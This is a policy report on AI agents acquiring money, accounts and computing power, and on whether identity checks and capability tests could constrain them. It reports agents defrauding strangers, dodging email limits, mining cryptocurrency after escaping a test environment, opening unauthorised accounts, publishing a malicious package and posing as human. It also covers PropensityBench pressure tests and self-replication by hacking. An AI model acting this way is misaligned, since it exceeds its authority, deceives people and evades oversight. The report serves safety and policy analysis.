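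Almost every online account requires someone to accept terms, so a model that always refused to do this could open few accounts without help, even if it was good at filling in forms. A developer could probably train a model to stop refusing. For now, a test that counts only completed sign-ups would rank Gemini 4 Neon above the other two without showing whether they were less capable or less willing to accept terms.

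### A café and a shop

Andon Labs' physical businesses have run for much longer. The café's agent, Mona, uses Google's Gemini and instructs human baristas through a messaging app. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised jobs. This is the most impressive set of acquisitions by any agent in these trials, but Mona was backed by a real company. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed the lease. Suppliers who asked would have found an existing business at a real address.

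By 12 May, about four weeks after opening, the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its budget. Some of that went on setup, and some on 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed the limit on how much text the model can process at once, which left it without a record of earlier orders. The business hasn't recovered. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running Mona costs at least as much as the café takes in.

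The San Francisco shop has done no better. Its agent, Luna, predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. A local reporter who visited in September found no customers and a business losing money fast (described in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026)). Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026), so they would have an employer to sue if Luna stopped paying them.

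Agents do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 over five runs. A later version of the same model failed to sell anything in MMM-Bench. The two tests aren't equivalent, because the simulation supplies customers that a real business would have to find. Real customers can also manipulate an agent, as when *Wall Street Journal* journalists persuaded the AI running an earlier vending machine to give away its entire stock.

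The trials are decent evidence that a leading model can't yet be relied on to support itself by honest trade, even with a bank account and starting capital. They are weaker evidence about whether any agent could. Three days is a very short time for a new business, and many human founders would have no results by then either. The agents also used expensive models, and a cheaper one might have broken even on the same sales. Finally, the organisers stopped fraud when they saw it, but an agent's owner might not, and a criminal operation doesn't need willing customers.

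### Measuring what agents would do

Most of these agents had instructions to make money, so their efforts to get it are weak evidence of whether an agent would seek money unasked. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure such tendencies separately from ability. It gave models simulated tools, so that using a dangerous ability took no skill, and recorded which tool each model chose.

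1. The agent gets a job, such as managing a company's computers, and a task to complete.
2. It has two tools that would complete the task. One is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would do.
3. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault isn't its own.
4. Messages then put the agent under growing pressure, in up to twelve stages. They may cite a deadline, a shortage of money or computing power, a threat to the agent itself, or a chance to gain more power.
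5. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out.

The benchmark has 979 scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure, which makes 5,874 tasks. Of the scenarios, 199 concern what Sehwag and colleagues call self-proliferation, meaning that a model reproduces, modifies or deploys itself outside human oversight. Of these, 35 are about acquiring and managing resources, and the others cover abilities such as self-duplication, survival and avoiding detection.

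Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the forbidden tool 79% of the time, the highest rate among the models, while OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. The rate for o4-mini, another OpenAI model, rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless name but kept its description and the warnings the same. This suggests that o4-mini had avoided the tool partly because its name was alarming, and not only because of the consequences. This matters for resource acquisition because the tools used for it usually have dull names, such as "create account" or "increase quota".

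These scores combine all four of the benchmark's areas, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so 79% is not the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro would acquire resources. It is also not a rate for ordinary use, because the agent could never finish its task safely and had to hold out through twelve rounds of pressure to avoid a failure. A person might also give in under these conditions.

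Still, the set-up is less artificial than it looks, because a similar situation arose in Bottleneck Labs' second trial without anyone designing it as a test of propensity. The agents reached their email limits, which closed the permitted channel, while their deadline was approaching and another tool was available. Two of the seven agents used that tool.

Agents may also hide that they are AI. Wynne tested eight flagship models in *Is This a Bot?*. All eight concealed that they were AI systems when the operator told them to, and seven claimed to be human without instruction when the task rewarded it. A sign-up form that asks whether the applicant is human gives agents the same incentive, so a site can't rely on them to disclose that they are AI.

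### Unrequested accounts, purchases and mining

The clearest known case of an agent acquiring resources without permission comes from a December 2025 study by researchers linked with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They reported that an experimental agent had got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency, according to Live Science. Mining means doing calculations for a cryptocurrency network in return for new coins. It is an unusually direct way to turn computing power into money because it requires no customer or bank, only an address where the network can send the coins.

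This case shows that an agent can begin acquiring resources without being told to. It doesn't prove Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will seek resources unless someone counteracts the tendency, because the behavior could be a quirk of one agent's training. Nor does it show that the agent had any plan for the coins. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, which is compatible with this case because mining coins is a much smaller step than copying oneself.

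In the other incidents of 2026, agents acquired things to carry out tasks they had been assigned. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 opened accounts because it needed them to publish its package. Bottleneck Labs' Qwen agent bought its second email subscription to send more sales messages. The Qwen agent had a budget and a broad instruction, so the purchase was arguably within its authority. Nobody had authorised Claude Mythos 5 to open accounts on real services, although it had been told it was working in a simulation.

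In these cases, each acquisition is small and has an ordinary purpose, so a company that watches only for agents hoarding money or computing power would miss them. An acquisition with an ordinary purpose can still be harmful, as when Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package.

It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that the model sometimes takes or attempts actions the user did not ask for, though at low absolute rates. Low rates can still produce many incidents if a model is widely used. If an agent did something unrequested in one session out of 100,000, a service with ten million sessions a day would have a hundred such cases. Most might be trivial, such as creating an extra file, and only the provider's logs could show how many involved opening an account or making a payment.

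## Would identifying agents and computing customers close the gaps?

A provider's logs can show that an agent opened an account or paid a bill, but they often don't show whose agent it was. Some proposals would require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers, much as banks do. Others would require agents to carry proof of whom they act for, an idea known as "know your agent" (KYA).

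### Customer checks for large computing orders

Egan and Heim (2023) made the best-known proposal for identifying computing customers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to know who was training the most powerful models, and to keep firms linked to China's military from renting chips that they couldn't legally buy. The proposal had little to do with runaway agents.

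Under their scheme, cloud companies and other computing providers would have to verify any customer whose total use passed a threshold. They suggested starting at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. The government would review the threshold regularly, since developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing.

A customer above the threshold would have to supply its registration papers, a list of its directors, a broad explanation of what the computing was for, and the name, birth date, nationality, home address and ID number of each beneficial owner. The provider would check these details against government registers, keep records, and watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose. It would report customers to the government only if they matched a "high-risk" profile, for instance because they were on a sanctions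 list or the source of their money was unclear. A company run by an agent and funded from an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet might well match that profile.

The provider already bills by the chip-hour, so it can convert those hours into a total number of operations without looking at anybody's code or data. Egan and Heim suggest issuing warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cutting off any customer who reaches it without passing the checks.

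The paper discusses agents only in a footnote. The footnote describes a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power, perhaps to copy itself, and recommends making sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. But the paper does not cover the computing needed to run a trained model, which is mostly what such an agent would want.

### How long one server takes to reach the threshold

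A provider can work out a customer's total, *F*, from the number of chips *n*, the time *t* in seconds and the operations each chip performs per second, *r*:

F = n × t × r

Suppose an agent wants to host a large open model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. The model takes up 700 gigabytes. A server with eight high-end AI chips, each with about 140 gigabytes of memory, has 1,120 gigabytes, which is enough for one copy and some working space. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the server can perform at most

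8 × (3.15 × 10⁷) × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10²³

operations in a year. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵. The agent could therefore run its server flat out for about 80 years before the provider had to verify it, and the 50% warning would come after 40. A smaller model might need only one chip.

The threshold would catch a large population of agents. A thousand such servers would reach it in about a month if one customer rented them all from one provider. If the customer spread them evenly over 20 providers, they would take more than a year and a half to reach it at any of them. Egan and Heim expect customers to split orders this way, as people split bank deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, and suggest that providers share information about their customers. Competition law may restrict this, though cryptographic methods can identify the customers that providers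 have in common without revealing the others.

Rent is a more serious obstacle for a single agent. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the eight-chip server costs about $4,000 a week, which is 20 times what the blog-writing agent in Qu and colleagues' example earned.

Egan and Heim also mention a tiered version, with light checks on all cloud customers and full due diligence only above the threshold. The light checks would affect agents far more, because they would apply even to a server that costs a few dollars a month.

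### The US rule and the bill in Congress

The US government proposed something close to the tiered version in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers' transactions that could result in training a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the duty to identify customers extended to foreign resellers, and the Commerce Secretary was to decide later what counted as a large model.

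The identification duty had no computing threshold, so it would have covered an agent that posed as a foreign customer renting one small server. An agent that posed as an American, or acted through an American front, would have faced much less scrutiny.

The rule appears never to have taken effect. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025. In June 2026 FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tighter controls on China, was still urging the government to require cloud providers to run KYC checks.

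Attention has since moved to export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China but don't clearly cover renting the same chips over the internet. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) says cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate it. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. It was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

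Crowell & Moring advises cloud companies to prepare to verify customers more thoroughly, particularly foreign ones with possible links to China. If a provider checked every customer, an AI agent would find it harder to rent computing without human help. But a provider could comply by focusing on large orders of controlled chips, which would not affect an agent that needs only an ordinary server.

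### The parts of a KYA scheme

KYA checks the agent at the moment it acts, whatever it is buying. Proposals differ in detail but generally combine the following parts.

| Part | What a seller learns | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifier | Whether this is the agent it dealt with before | Which model is running, since the operator can change it |
| Responsible person or firm | Whom to contact or sue | Whether that person really controls the agent |
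| Proof of delegated authority | That the principal authorised this agent | Whether the principal would want this purchase |
| Limits | What the agent may buy, for how much and until when | How much it has already spent elsewhere |
| Logs | What the agent did, if a dispute arises | Why it did it |
| Revocation | Whether the permission still stands | Whether the principal has noticed a problem |

GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a global system of company identification codes, proposes "Agent Mandate Credentials" that would prove which organisation an agent belongs to and what that organisation lets it do. Card networks and technology companies are building their own versions, several of which are described by Stephen T, who responded as an individual to a Financial Stability Board consultation. Google's protocol uses signed records called Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates, so a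 shop can compare what the user asked for with what the agent put in the basket. Mastercard ties payment tokens to particular agents and keeps signed records of the user's intention as evidence for disputes.

### Checking a signed delegation

The technique is the same kind of digital signature, with a private and a public key, that authorizes transfers from a cryptocurrency wallet. In the earlier example, the engineer's agent is supposed to rent a server for one month at $50.

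1. The engineer's firm proves its identity to an issuer, such as a bank. The issuer signs a credential stating that a certain public key belongs to that firm.
2. The agent's software creates its own pair of keys. The public one serves as its identifier.
3. The firm signs a mandate: the agent with this public key may rent servers, for at most $50 per order, until the end of the month.
4. The agent places an order with a cloud provider, signs it with its own key, and attaches the mandate and the credential.
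5. The provider checks the three signatures. The agent's must match the key in the mandate, the firm's must match the key in the credential, and the issuer must be one that the provider trusts.
6. The provider compares the order with the limits and the date, and looks up whether the firm or the issuer has revoked anything. A number that nobody has used before, included in each order, keeps a thief from copying an old order and sending it again.
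7. The provider accepts the order, refuses it or asks a human at the firm, and keeps the signed documents.

If the agent tried to reserve the larger machine for a year, at $6,000, the provider would see the $50 limit and refuse, so there would be no dispute over who owes the money.

Signatures don't prevent every unwanted purchase. A provider can enforce a limit on each order, but only a bank or card network that handles all the payments could enforce a monthly total across many sellers. And if a malicious web page tricks the agent into renting a useless $50 server, every signature is still valid. Gong's principle of "bounded autonomy", under which an agent may do only what its principal can safely delegate, therefore depends on how well the principal chooses the limits.

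### Pilots in Hong Kong and at the card networks

Hong Kong has the most active regulators in this area. On 2 November 2026 its banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, launched Project SAGE to study how to verify an agent's identity and authority. 金融界's *香港金管局公布四项金融科技措施 涵盖AI代理及跨境支付等* (2026) reports that the regulator also issued a discussion paper that day, asking the industry about liability, a KYA standard and whether to set up a central register of trusted agents. The regulator has announced no duty to register, and it presented shopping and treasury agents as subjects for study, not live services, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026). *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reports that the industry has welcomed the paper, although smaller banks may struggle with model governance.

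Hong Kong's four financial regulators are also running a sandbox for trials. FinanceAsia's *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox* reports that 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners are testing 36 uses. In one, the payments arm of the telephone company HKT is developing an "Agentic ID" that ties each agent to a verified person or firm. LiveNews.co.nz's *HKT to participate in GenA.I. Sandbox++ to develop AI Agent identity verification* (2026), a press release, says existing customer checks cannot establish who is responsible for an agent's actions. HKT announced the trial in August and doesn't appear to have published results.

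In October, Visa began a pilot using real payments with BILL and Billtrust, two companies that handle business invoices. When an agent starts to pay an invoice that the buyer has approved, Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to authenticate the agent, and BILL then completes the payment, according to Daly's *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (2026). No human has to authenticate the payment itself, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026).

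The buyer's approval still matters, because proof that the paying agent is genuine does not reveal that an invoice is fake. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, the agent built on Qwen billed strangers for work they had never ordered.

J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys, has tested a full signed mandate with Hyundai Card, a Korean credit card company. Hyundai Card's agent managed a euro account in Frankfurt and could request currency trades to keep enough money in it. An agent at Kinexys verified the requester's identity, compared the request with the mandate, and could then carry out the trade, pass the request to a person or refuse it. Daly reports that the first phase is complete and that later phases will involve one agent dealing with many others.

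These pilots show that the checks can work between companies that already know each other, but not how often the checks would let through a stolen key or a forged mandate. No such error rates seem to be public. Daly also thinks the pilots are far from letting agents choose suppliers and negotiate terms by themselves.

In a narrower test by HSBC and Ant Digital, AI agents paid for services in amounts under $2 using tokenised deposits, which are bank deposits in the form of digital tokens (Chowdhary, 2026, *HSBC, Ant Digital Test AI-Agent Micropayments*). The payments settled in real time, but on a test network, so the test is better evidence about the speed of small payments than about fraud.

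Several companies base the agent's proof on an existing identity check, as Stripe does when it vouches for a user to Cloudflare. Fortune (2026) reports that American Express authenticates its cardholders before they can use agents and gives payment credentials only to verified agents. A new version of Visa's wallet for agents also uses payment credentials to verify them, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). Reusing a check is cheap and quick, but it carries over any mistake the bank made in the original.

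An identifier is also of limited use if only one network recognises it. Gordon reports that in September Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began work on letting card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise each other's trusted agents, through a platform convened by Singapore's central bank.

### Proving that a user is human without a name

A discussion forum may not care who its users are, as long as each account belongs to a different human being. *Proof-of-personhood* credentials would let somebody show this without giving a name. An issuer checks once that the applicant is a real person who has no credential yet, perhaps with a passport or an iris scan, and the applicant's phone then holds a secret number *s*. For each website, the phone calculates a code:

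N = H(s, site)

*H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The phone sends the website the code *N* and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the code came from a valid credential without revealing which one. The same person always gets the same code at the same site, so the site can limit each person to one account. Codes at different sites look unrelated, so the sites can't combine their records to track a user.

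An agent without a credential could open an account at a site that required one only if someone lent it theirs. Requiring credentials would limit agents more than a CAPTCHA does, because a hundred accounts at one site would need a hundred lenders. But the privacy that protects honest users also protects people who lend their credentials. If an agent's server starts sending spam, the provider can block the code behind the account but can't give the police the lender's name.

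Enrolling for the credentials also reduces people's privacy, because the issuer must make sure that nobody enrols twice. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, does this by scanning people's irises. Hong Kong's privacy regulator ordered it to stop there in 2024, finding that it collected more biometric data than it needed. An issuer that relies on passports avoids the scan but excludes people without a passport. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have no suitable phone or can't complete a biometric check because of a disability. Having several issuers with different methods would exclude fewer people, but one person could then get a credential from each.

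### What each proposal would stop

| Proposal | Delegated access | Fronted access | Unaided access |
|---|---|---|---|
| KYC above a training threshold | Continues | Continues, with the owners on record for very large orders | Continues for a single server |
| Identity check on every cloud customer | Continues | Continues, with a name on record | Stops at providers that comply and detect false identities |
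| Optional KYA | Continues, with fewer false alarms | Continues | Continues |
| KYA that a seller requires of every agent | Continues within the mandate | Continues, with a name and a log | Stops if the seller can recognise an agent that poses as a human |
| Proof of personhood | Continues if the site lets a person lend the credential to an agent | Continues, for one account per person at each site | Stops unless the agent gets hold of a credential |

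KYA helps honest users most. Lev Brodsky, an executive at the payments company FinteqHub, told Daly that fraud detectors treat a 3 a.m. purchase from a cloud server as suspicious, though it is routine for an agent doing what its owner asked. A signature would let the detector distinguish such an agent from a thief.

An agent can avoid identification by leaving out the signature and posing as an ordinary visitor. To keep such agents out, a shop would have to turn away everyone who is neither a registered agent nor a proven human, including many innocent customers. Supporters can reply that registration still helps indirectly, because once most honest agents identify themselves, a shop can treat the remaining automated traffic with more suspicion. This is plausible for large shops with good bot detection, but a small seller might not bother. Delaware's proposed AI companies have the same limitation,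 since nobody has to form one.

Fronts are a harder problem, because they would pass these checks as they pass a bank's, and could sign a valid mandate that sets no real limits. The scheme would at least record who signed, and the signature would make it difficult to deny responsibility later. A central register could also reveal that one person had signed for 500 agents, which separate registers at each bank would miss, although some legitimate businesses will also run that many. For fronted access, the register may therefore be the most important question in Hong Kong's paper.

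Computing providers would have less information about their customers than Egan and Heim expected. The pair hoped that a US register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would help expose shell companies, but the government has since exempted American companies from it.

Sellers outside the rules weaken every proposal in the table. Egan and Heim thought that even a US-only scheme would matter worldwide, because US companies dominate cloud computing, and that the US government could press other countries by threatening to withhold chips. That argument is fairly good for training runs, which need thousands of scarce chips in one place, but much weaker for an agent that needs only one server, which a small foreign company or an anonymous seller on a cryptocurrency marketplace can supply. Rules also need enforcement at home. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972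 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 penalty and reports rose sharply.

The payment companies between buyers and sellers might reach some of these outsiders. If the facilitators that process x402 payments required a signed mandate, sellers who used them wouldn't have to check for one themselves. Sellers can settle payments directly instead, so this would make checks harder, but not impossible, to avoid.

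Lawful users would bear most of the expense. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms in the United States spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. They expected their own scheme to be cheap because it would affect only a handful of customers. But the government would have to lower the threshold roughly a thousandfold to catch the eight-chip server within its first month, and full due diligence would then apply to university laboratories and small start-ups. Light checks on every customer would cost less per person, but they would also end anonymous hosting for journalists and dissidents, and an agent could still get its server if someone agreed to act as its front.

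## Which of these abilities should be tested as dangerous capabilities?

A person willing to act as a front can get an AI agent past all the proposed identity checks, so before releasing a model, developers could test whether it can find such a person and persuade them to help. They could also test whether it can open accounts, rent servers or form companies. But tests take time and money, and they are worth running only if a developer would act differently depending on the result.

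Tests for dangerous capabilities usually cover abilities such as helping to make a biological weapon, where a single success could kill many people. Opening a bank account doesn't harm anyone by itself, so whether to test for it depends on what the account lets an agent do, and on whether the agent could do the same things another way.

### Is access to cryptocurrency dangerous in itself?

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that merely being able to access cryptocurrency and smart contracts should count as a dangerous capability. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold coins and pay them out when its conditions are met.

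1. Safety researchers commonly treat the ability to acquire resources as a dangerous capability, because resources help with almost any goal and are a step towards self-replication.
2. People can exchange cryptocurrency for goods and services so easily that acquiring it is practically the same as acquiring resources.
3. Nobody can normally reverse a transfer or delete a smart contract, and addresses on the blockchain carry no names.
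4. An agent with access to cryptocurrency can therefore gather resources and do harm in ways that are unusually hard to trace or undo.

The main example is an agent whose operator tells it to increase its holdings however it likes. The agent launches a pyramid scheme run by a smart contract. Even if the authorities find the agent and switch it off, the contract keeps taking money from new victims. The agent could also use a contract to offer a reward for a crime. Criminals have little reason to trust an anonymous stranger's promise to pay, but they can read the contract's code and see that it will pay them.

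The argument is weak where it moves from acquiring cryptocurrency to having access to it. Its second premise is about acquiring coins, but a new wallet contains none. Almost every current model could create a new wallet, so a test of access couldn't help a developer decide anything.

The third premise also has exceptions, which Marino and Juels acknowledge. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers have some control over the money, the Ethereum network has reversed transactions at least once, and a contract's author can build in a way to stop it. Two mishaps they cite are better evidence of carelessness than of danger. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000, and an attacker tricked another, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000 of ether. These losses are a good argument for spending limits.

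The argument is stronger for smart contracts, because a bank can close the account of an agent that no longer exists, while a contract without a stopping mechanism can go on collecting and paying out money. Testing what agents do with contracts would therefore be more useful than testing whether they can reach a blockchain. Most of the tests that Marino and Juels propose are of this kind. They would test whether agents with cryptocurrency tools create scams, hide where coins came from or trade on the dark web, and whether agents without those tools work out how to use cryptocurrency anyway.

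### METR's general measure

METR has taken the threat of uncontrolled agents seriously without testing for each step. In its November 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", METR found no decisive barrier to large numbers of uncontrolled agents, but gave low priority to a dedicated threshold. Even for a real threat, a separate threshold can add little if other tests would already have led a developer to take precautions.

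A year later, METR still focused on rogue replication as one of two threats in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It defined this as an AI system's ability to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and to avoid losing them to a shutdown. METR judged the risk mainly by the model's *time horizon*, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR projected that OpenAI's models might reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 in the worst case, and considered even 20 hours too short for rogue replication.

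This reasoning assumes that skill at software tasks is a good guide to the skills that rogue replication needs. The assumption is fair for some of those skills. For example, an agent that hosts itself would have to set up a language model to run reliably despite hardware failures, which is one of METR's examples of a task that takes an expert over 20 hours. The assumption is less convincing for recruiting a front or for finding customers, where Bottleneck Labs' first agent struggled.

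METR also argued that agents do worse in real settings than on benchmarks, and that avoiding fraud investigators and the police would demand far more reliability than a benchmark does. It therefore treated benchmark scores as rough upper limits on real ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, instead treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower limit, because better tools and prompts may later get more out of the same model. These views can both be right, since a model may fall short of its score in the real world today and exceed it next year with better software.

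METR could do without special tests while time horizons were short, because a short horizon is good evidence that a model can't run an independent operation. But METR's projection covered only six months, models have improved greatly since, and a long horizon doesn't show that a model can run one. As general measures stop ruling out the threat, tests of particular steps become more useful than they were in 2024.

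### If most people can rent a server, why test for it?

Some critics of ARA testing say that most people can buy computing power, so an agent that manages it has shown very little. They point out that the more plausible routes to catastrophe involve hacking at an expert level or better.

The critics are right that renting a server is an ordinary ability, but it can still matter when software has it. An agent may not be constrained by a body, a name or a shortage of time, as a person is, and a thousand copies of it may be able to rent servers too. The critics also underrate the work that follows, since hosting a large model takes the skill of a reasonably good software engineer.

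Easy tests can still help rule out dangerous capabilities, which was the purpose of the first ARA tests. Once leading models all pass an easy test, it no longer distinguishes between them, and developers should replace it with a harder one, such as keeping the server for six months.

Another objection is that payment is the easiest step to police. An agent may steal money where nobody can stop it, but it has to spend that money with companies that keep records and answer to governments, and the more machines it rents, the easier it is to notice. This objection is convincing for an agent that wants thousands of AI chips but much less so for one that wants eight, because many small firms rent out chips without asking many questions, and an agent could hire people to buy them in shops. One participant in this debate had rented three eight-chip servers the week before without any identity check.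 Policing payments would probably keep the number of uncontrolled agents small but would not eliminate them.

A few uncontrolled agents with a small number of chips would fall behind AI companies that have vastly more, unless the agents could improve themselves very efficiently. But if governments slowed AI development because of its risks, uncontrolled agents wouldn't have to obey, and their existence would make the slowdown less effective. People who expect such a slowdown therefore have more reason to want these tests.

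### When an agent can break in instead

The most serious objection to testing whether agents can open accounts is that some agents may not need accounts. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Palisade Research experiment in which models tried to copy themselves by hacking into other computers. Even a small open model running on a single AI chip succeeded in 33% of attempts. Larger models have since become much better at attacking real defences. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

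If an agent can take a server, a test of whether it can rent one may seem pointless. But a rented server has advantages, the most important of which is that it lasts. To keep *N* machines running when each lasts *L* days on average, an agent has to replace

N / L

machines a day. Suppose it wants 20. If owners discover a break-in after ten days on average, the agent needs two new victims every day, or 730 a year. If a paid server lasts a year, it needs only 20 new servers in that time. These lifetimes are invented, but each break-in also creates evidence and another owner with a reason to investigate.

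Being able to pay for computing also helps an agent expand to more machines. Most hacked computers lack the AI chips that a large model needs, and the firms that own such chips have good reason to monitor them. In the Palisade experiment, one model's weight file took up about 119 gigabytes, according to Live Science. A paying customer can transfer that much data without raising suspicion.

A hacked computer is also little help in dealing with landlords, employees and factories, because they usually want to know who will pay them. Criminals do hire people and buy goods without a legal identity, but they pay more, have fewer choices and can't go to court. An agent with a company could buy laboratory equipment or lease a warehouse much more easily than one with only stolen computing power.

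Legal access makes it harder for an agent to hide, because it leaves contracts, payment records and often a human name. Hacking therefore works best as a substitute for cloud rental in a short attack, and worst in a long operation that involves the physical world.

An agent could also combine the two routes. A stolen password can open a cloud account, and stolen cryptocurrency can pay for the next one. Hacking ability may therefore raise the risk from an agent that is only moderately good at handling money. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) to exclude harm that depends on abilities in its other tracked categories, which include cybersecurity. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but an agent that mixed some hacking with some fraud might fall below both thresholds.

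Agents running inside AI companies are a different problem, because the company has already paid for the computers they use. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its 2026 report on agents that might run inside these companies without human knowledge. Identity checks and tests of whether agents can open accounts would do little about such agents while they stayed on the company's computers.

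### What developers and the EU require

None of the three leading American developers appears to have a rule that makes release depend on whether a model can open accounts or form a company. They disagree on replication.

OpenAI classifies "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a Research Category. Its definition covers surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources, and committing crimes that together cause severe harm. OpenAI commits to testing every major release against a threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For Research Categories, it commits only to developing the threat model and better measurements. It says the threat model for replication isn't mature enough.

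The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules, describes three tiers of ability that could lead to humans losing control of a model. One example of the highest tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand "against active countermeasures". But a model in that tier would also be better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, so a cheap agent that supported itself through fraud but was otherwise mediocre would not qualify. OpenAI also calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

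The two documents also set very different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer document includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Agents that support themselves through small frauds could more plausibly reach the lower threshold, though ten thousand separate thefts may not count as a single incident.

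The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no threshold for replication or acquiring resources. Two of its four thresholds concern different levels of chemical and biological weapons. The other two concern AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out sabotage, and automated research. The policy requires regular reports on at least these threats, so Anthropic may examine replication but doesn't have to.

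Google DeepMind once had the most specific threshold. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, included a level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The company later removed that level, and the September 2025 version instead covers models that could reason well enough to undermine human control.

Developers can sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model and lists self-replication among the capabilities they should consider, but it leaves the choice of tests largely to them. A developer could therefore follow the code without testing whether its model can rent a server.

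thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to OpenAI's practice of defending only against threats that it can describe in detail, particularly for autonomous replication. Agents do find routes that nobody listed, as when two of them got round an email limit by sending invoices. But a developer still has to choose what to measure, and a vague worry doesn't tell its staff what to test on Monday. One compromise is to give the agent a goal, such as keeping a server running without a sponsor, and let it choose the route.

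OpenAI may change its position. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework.

### Four criteria for choosing tests

OpenAI follows a capability most closely when the threat is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Most of the abilities in this report would not meet the severity criterion, because opening an account or signing a contract isn't a catastrophe. Four narrower criteria seem more useful for choosing which steps towards independence to test.

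- *Hard to substitute.* If an agent without the ability could easily reach the same end another way, a poor score is little comfort.
- *Adds to delegation.* An ability matters more if it gives the agent something that an ordinary user could not simply lend it.
- *Hard to detect or reverse.* A website can delete a fake account in seconds, but nobody may notice a front for years.
- *Lawfully measurable.* Testers must be able to get a meaningful result without defrauding anyone.

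The table shows scores for nine abilities on each criterion, from 0 to 2, where 2 is the strongest reason to test. The scores are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the total.

| Ability | Hard to substitute | Adds to delegation | Hard to detect or reverse | Lawfully measurable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting a human front | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
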